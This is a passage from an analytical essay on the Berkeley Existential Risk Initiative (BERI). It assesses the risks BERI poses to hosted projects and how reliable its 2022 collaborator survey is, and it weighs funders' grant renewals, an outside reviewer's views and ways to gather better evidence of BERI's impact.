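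Legal restrictions on donations did not protect these groups. Once a host has spent earmarked money on something else, a project may have to sue or rely on charity. The adviser helping the federation close its program proposed a relief fund modeled on one in San Francisco, where local donors had raised millions of dollars after another host collapsed. The fund would give each project an amount equal or proportional to its loss (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

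BERI has some protection against the Philadelphia problem. It still had unrestricted net assets at the end of 2024, so on paper it was not borrowing from its projects to cover its own costs. That is a much better sign than a growing deficit, although the tax filing does not show whether BERI had enough cash to cover every project's balance on a given day.

BERI's rapid growth and small staff are more worrying. It had two full-time core employees in January 2024, and each new project since then has brought another budget to track and more people to pay. The lapse in its California registration, recorded in March 2025, was also more serious for hosted projects than for university groups, because hosted projects may have no other charity through which to raise money. BERI planned to add several staff in the year after its 2026 advertisement, which should help if it hires them before taking on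 many more projects.

A project also cannot assume that another host would quickly take it in. A reader of *Announcing SparkWell*, the launch notice for a newer sponsor, worried about a shortage of hosts in the effective altruism movement after the FTX crash. There are more hosts now, but each limits the subject and size of the projects it accepts, and moving employees and contracts takes time.

A project can reduce the danger by asking for regular statements of its balance and agreeing in advance how it could move to another charity. BERI's payments to MATS are a useful precedent, but they took more than a year to complete, and BERI was solvent when MATS chose to leave.

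## What the evidence says about BERI's usefulness

In January 2022, BERI asked people it had helped what would have happened to their projects without it. Their answers are the most direct public evidence of whether BERI is useful. There is little independent evidence because hardly anyone outside BERI's circle has written about it, so Timelines Wiki's history of BERI relies mainly on BERI's own blog and reports.

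### The January 2022 survey

BERI sent the survey to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations. It favored people it had helped recently. It had helped 47 of the 58 in 2021, and the rest had worked with BERI especially closely before that. Twenty-eight people answered anonymously. They estimated what share of their own projects fell into each group below, and BERI averaged their estimates.

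| Effect of BERI's involvement | Average share of projects |
|---|---|
| The project would probably not have happened without BERI | 35 percent |
| It would have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's time or effort | 54 percent |
| BERI made it slower or more difficult | 1 percent |

The first two figures leave about 11 percent of projects that BERI did not improve.

The written comments were mostly about speed and ease. One respondent praised "simple, straightforward help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible." Another liked that BERI was willing to support experiments and required little administrative time. A third was unsure whether they could have set up their organization without BERI. A fourth wrote that BERI always tried to solve the problems they brought and solved most of them.

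BERI published only four answers about what people disliked, and two contained no real complaint. One respondent wished there were more of BERI, and another could not think of anything. A third said BERI's advice was good about 90 percent of the time, but that they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition.

The fourth complaint came from the person who had to move operations elsewhere after leaving a supported group and wanted BERI to help for longer. This shows that they valued the service, but also that someone else could provide at least part of it.

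BERI left out one comment because it could not make it anonymous, and did not indicate whether it was favorable.

### How far to trust the percentages

The response rate was 48 percent. People who had gained little from BERI had less reason to answer, which would make the results too favorable. But some heavy users may have been too busy to reply.

The effect on the 35 percent figure is easy to calculate. If the 30 people who did not reply would have given an average answer of *x* percent, the average for all 58 would be

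(28 × 35 + 30 × *x*) ÷ 58.

| Average answer among the 30 who did not reply | Average for all 58 |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 17 percent |
| 17.5 percent (half the respondents' average) | 26 percent |
| 35 percent (the same) | 35 percent |
| 70 percent (twice as high) | 53 percent |

So even if BERI made no decisive difference to anyone who didn't reply, it would still have made one to about one project in six on average. That would be a good result if the help was cheap, such as a few hours of a contractor's time, but less impressive if BERI had paid for a full-time engineer.

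The calculation assumes that the 28 people who replied were right, which is harder to check. They had to guess what would have happened without BERI, and could easily have overlooked alternatives they never had to look for. They also had reasons to be generous, since BERI's help was free and about ten of its groups were still in a trial period. Anonymity reduced the pressure to be polite, but probably didn't remove it. BERI had to delete names and other identifying details from the comments before publishing them, so its staff could presumably tell who had written some of them.

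BERI also gave every respondent equal weight, and acknowledged that this wrongly assumed it had worked on the same number of projects with each collaborator. If one professor had a single project that depended entirely on BERI, and another had nine that would all have happened anyway, their answers of 100 percent and 0 percent would average 50 percent, although only one project in ten depended on BERI. The average could instead be too low if the heaviest users were also the most dependent. BERI did not report how many of the 14 groups the answers came from, so a few large groups may have supplied most of them.

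Only 23 people answered the question about harm. Twenty-two answered zero and one answered 20 percent, for an average of just under 1 percent. If the five people who skipped the question had also answered 20 percent, the average would have been about 4 percent. BERI seems to have caused little trouble for the people who replied, though anyone who stopped using BERI after a bad experience would have been less likely to fill in its survey.

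A larger problem is that the survey counted all projects equally. A "project" could be a workshop, a website or a year of software development, and BERI did not ask what any of them had achieved. It also did not ask how long the delays would have been or how many hours were saved, so the 54 percent figure combines projects that would have been a day late with projects that would have been a year late.

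The survey is good evidence that many researchers found BERI helpful and easy to deal with. The 35 percent figure is much less reliable, and a cautious donor should probably assume a lower figure. The survey can support about as much as Bernath, posting as sawyer that July, told job applicants when he summed up the results as "people like BERI".

### Later surveys, predictions and goals

BERI surveyed its collaborators again in 2024. Elizabeth Cooper linked to the results in BERI's recruitment post that October but quoted no figures. She wrote that BERI had numerous examples of projects that would not have happened without its support, but she described none. The second survey is useful mainly for comparison with the earlier one, because BERI had taken on many new groups since 2022 and a fall in satisfaction would suggest that it was growing faster than its staff could manage.

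BERI also published predictions about its activities for the following year at the end of its 2020 and 2021 annual reports. In January 2024, BERI (2024) added a list of goals, which it hoped would make it more transparent and accountable, and invited readers to comment.

Goals are more useful than predictions for judging a charity. If BERI predicts that it will spend $2 million and does so, it shows that it can plan a budget, but it may still have wasted the money. When BERI sets a goal, it commits to something it considers worth doing, and outsiders can criticize both the goal and the result. But BERI chooses its own goals, so it can make them easy, and reaching them would not show that the researchers it helped had accomplished anything.

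BERI's spending plans give a rough idea of how well it could forecast. In late 2020 it planned to spend about $2.5 million in 2021, and it spent $2.45 million, according to its tax filing. A year later it planned to spend about $2 million in 2022 but spent $3.43 million, over 70 percent more. BERI's income more than doubled that year, partly because of donations for the MATS training program, so it probably exceeded its plan because it grew unexpectedly, not because it budgeted carelessly. Still, the gap shows how hard it was for BERI to plan even a year ahead when a few donors could change its size so quickly.

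The natural place to review BERI's 2024 goals was its annual report for that year, but in July 2025 the latest report on its transparency page was still the one for 2023. In April 2026, BERI announced *Coming Up for Air*, its first blog post in nearly two years and a general account of its past and its plans. If BERI did review its 2024 goals in public, it probably did so very late. A late review is less useful, since a donor deciding whether to give in 2025 needed to know how 2024 had gone.

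BERI also reports few results on its current website. On the 2026 home page, it promises that researchers can "move faster, think deeper, and do more", but the figures below this slogan are totals for collaborations, people, dollars and years, which could all increase without any researcher working faster.

### What funders' renewals show

BERI had offered to show funders its private records, so their decisions to give again are some evidence of its usefulness. Open Philanthropy renewed its support for BERI's work with CHAI at least three times between 2017 and 2022. It also renewed its funding for CHAI's interns, for BERI's work on AI standards, and for BERI's general costs.

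Open Philanthropy published little explanation for its support. When it renewed the CHAI grant in November 2019, it described the grant's purpose, earlier support and focus area, but did not explain what the earlier engineers had achieved. Daniel Dewey, the grant investigator, reviewed the description but did not write it. BERI's staff also reviewed it before publication, which is a sensible way to catch factual errors, but a description that the recipient has checked is unlikely to contain criticism.

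The later notices follow the same pattern. The one on Good Ventures' website about CHAI's computing cluster lists what BERI would buy and refers back to the 2019 grant, and Open Philanthropy's 2024 notice about AI standards refers back to one from April 2022. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy gave money for a larger group of new collaborators because BERI's services would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". BERI describes itself in almost the same words, so this looks like a summary of BERI's case rather than an independent finding.

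Renewals are still some evidence of BERI's usefulness, because a funder that had heard bad reports from CHAI, Stuart Russell's research center, would probably have stopped giving or paid the university instead. But most of these grants were earmarked, and a funder that admires CHAI might keep paying for its engineers even if it considered BERI only adequate. General support is better evidence because it lets BERI decide how to spend the money. Open Philanthropy gave general support a second time, though in much smaller amounts than it gave for CHAI.

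The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for BERI's work again, several years after making the first grant BERI ever received. But the fund's managers had changed by then, so the person who made the first grant did not decide on the later ones. Outsiders also see only the grants that funders made, and would not see any decision not to give after a funder looked at BERI's records.

### An outside reviewer's opinion

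From 2016 to 2021, a pseudonymous reviewer published a yearly comparison of AI safety charities for donors. The reviewer usually read an organization's papers from the past year and compared them with its budget. This method did not work for BERI, which publishes little research of its own and doesn't insist that the researchers it helps acknowledge it. The reviewer had to judge BERI by its strategy and its people instead.

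The 2020 comparison was favorable to BERI. The reviewer thought AI safety needed university groups because they connected it to mainstream academia, but worried that they were inefficient. They depended on a central university, and their academics could move into other subjects. Giving through BERI let a donor strengthen academic research while keeping the money tied to existential risk. The reviewer's one concern about BERI was that it was close to a one-man operation, run by Bernath, whom the reviewer knew much less well than Critch, but the reviewer still expected to donate.

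In 2021 the reviewer gave to the Long-Term Future Fund, and would probably have chosen BERI second. By then the reviewer had noticed that BERI seldom refused requests from groups it had accepted, and advised donors who disliked those groups to give elsewhere. The reviewer also doubted that a small donor would achieve much by earmarking a gift. If someone gives BERI $500 for CSER, BERI can spend $500 less of its unrestricted money on CSER, leaving the center with the same amount.

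This is the most detailed assessment of BERI by someone who neither funded it on a large scale nor used its services. But in 2021 the reviewer warned readers to assume a possible conflict of interest with every organization in the comparison, because of ties the reviewer could not disclose individually. The assessment also rests on an argument about how BERI ought to help, and the reviewer did not measure whether BERI's collaborators did more or better research than similar groups.

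In 2021 the reviewer also asked organizations which charity, apart from themselves, they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer. The organizations probably included CHAI, FHI and CSER, three of BERI's main collaborators, which could have named BERI. The result is weak evidence against BERI, since some organizations declined to answer and a research group may think first of whoever funds researchers. But it suggests that people can like BERI very much without considering it the best use of the next donation.

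An employee of CSER, which used BERI's services, replied to the 2020 comparison. The employee agreed that BERI was a great organization and a good choice for donors, but pointed out that donors could also give directly to FHI, CHAI and CSER. This is a fair point, because a group can spend a direct gift on salaries for its own academics, which BERI cannot provide.

The reply also happened to show why a donor might prefer BERI. CHAI's online donation page was broken at the time, so donors had to call the university's gift office to give by credit card. FHI was an even less reliable choice, because Oxford's philosophy faculty froze its fundraising that year.

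### What would have happened without BERI

BERI's usefulness depended on the kind of help it gave. CHAI would have had a website without BERI, because a doctoral student had been maintaining it. CHAI could probably also have rented computing power from a cloud company, or waited for the university to buy the machines. BERI made these things easier. Its help is more likely to have been decisive when a university had refused to hire someone or had no way to pay them in time. The CHAI workshop mentioned in BERI (2017) falls between these cases, because the researchers might have managed by themselves with a good deal of trouble.

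By 2026, several other charities also offered to host projects, so BERI was probably easier to replace as a host than as a helper for groups inside universities.

Even a correct answer to BERI's question would overstate BERI's effect on the field. Suppose BERI hires an engineer for a laboratory that could not otherwise have hired one. The laboratory's project did depend on BERI, but if the engineer would otherwise have worked on AI safety for another organization, the field gains only the difference in value between the two jobs. Similarly, a donor who could not give through BERI might have given to the university, or to a charity that would have used the money better.

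Some of BERI's possible benefits don't appear in the survey either. A professor may plan a more ambitious workshop because she knows that BERI will find the venue and pay the caterer. If a university follows BERI's example and speeds up its own purchasing, groups that have never heard of BERI will benefit. Nobody has tried to estimate these effects.

### What saved time is worth

According to the survey, BERI's help mostly saved people time, and the value of that time depends on how they used it. Suppose a professor would normally spend 200 hours on research in a semester, and BERI pays an assistant $5,000 for work that frees 20 more hours. If she spends those hours on research and they are as productive as the rest, she does 10 percent more research.

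Two donors could accept every number in BERI's survey and still disagree about whether the money was well spent. A donor who values the professor's research that semester at $1 million would value the extra work at $100,000, twenty times what BERI spent. Another who values the research at $10,000 would value the extra work at only $1,000 and conclude that BERI had wasted most of the money. The extra hours may also be worth less than her average hour, because she was probably already doing her most important work first.

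Nobody knows which donor is closer to the truth, since research on existential risk is meant to prevent events that have never happened. Some of it could even do harm. A technique that makes an AI system easier to control may also make it more useful, which could encourage companies to build more powerful systems sooner. If that risk outweighed the benefit, BERI would do more harm by working more efficiently, even though its collaborators would be just as satisfied.

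Speed matters most when there is a deadline. Guidance on AI standards is much less useful after legislators have written the law, and a safety method is less useful once companies have released the systems it was meant for. AI has been developing much faster than universities change their hiring rules, which is a good reason for BERI's emphasis on acting quickly. Speed matters less in subjects such as the philosophy of humanity's long-run future, where a paper may be almost as useful a year later.

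### What better evidence would look like

BERI could learn a lot by asking its question earlier, when a group makes a substantial request. It could ask what the group would do if BERI said no, and record the reply before anyone knows how the project will turn out. It could then follow up on the requests it turns down. If most of those projects went ahead anyway, its collaborators were probably overestimating how much they needed it. BERI refuses few requests from groups it has accepted, so it would also have to follow up with people who lose its support, such as the survey respondent who had left a supported group.

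Cooper wrote in 2024 that BERI's staff "obsessively" tracked their time, so BERI could fairly easily add up the hours and money it spent on each group. It could then weight the survey answers by these totals, so that a $200,000 engineering project would count for much more than a $200 software subscription. This would show donors whether BERI made the most difference where it spent the most.

A fairer comparison would require groups that BERI did not help. When BERI has more good applicants than places, it could choose at random among those it considers about equally promising and survey all of them a year later. Such an experiment might involve only ten or twenty groups, which is enough to detect a large difference in hiring time but far too few to show an effect on research quality, which varies greatly between groups. To assess quality, outside experts could rate the finished projects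 without knowing which ones BERI had supported. Their ratings would still be opinions, but not those of people who had received free help.

With a donor's permission, BERI could also offer each group a choice between $10,000 worth of its services and a $10,000 gift to the group's university account. The choice would be more informative than praise, because a professor can praise a free service without giving anything up but would have to forgo the cash to choose BERI's help. If most groups took the cash, BERI would learn that its collaborators value its services at less than they cost.
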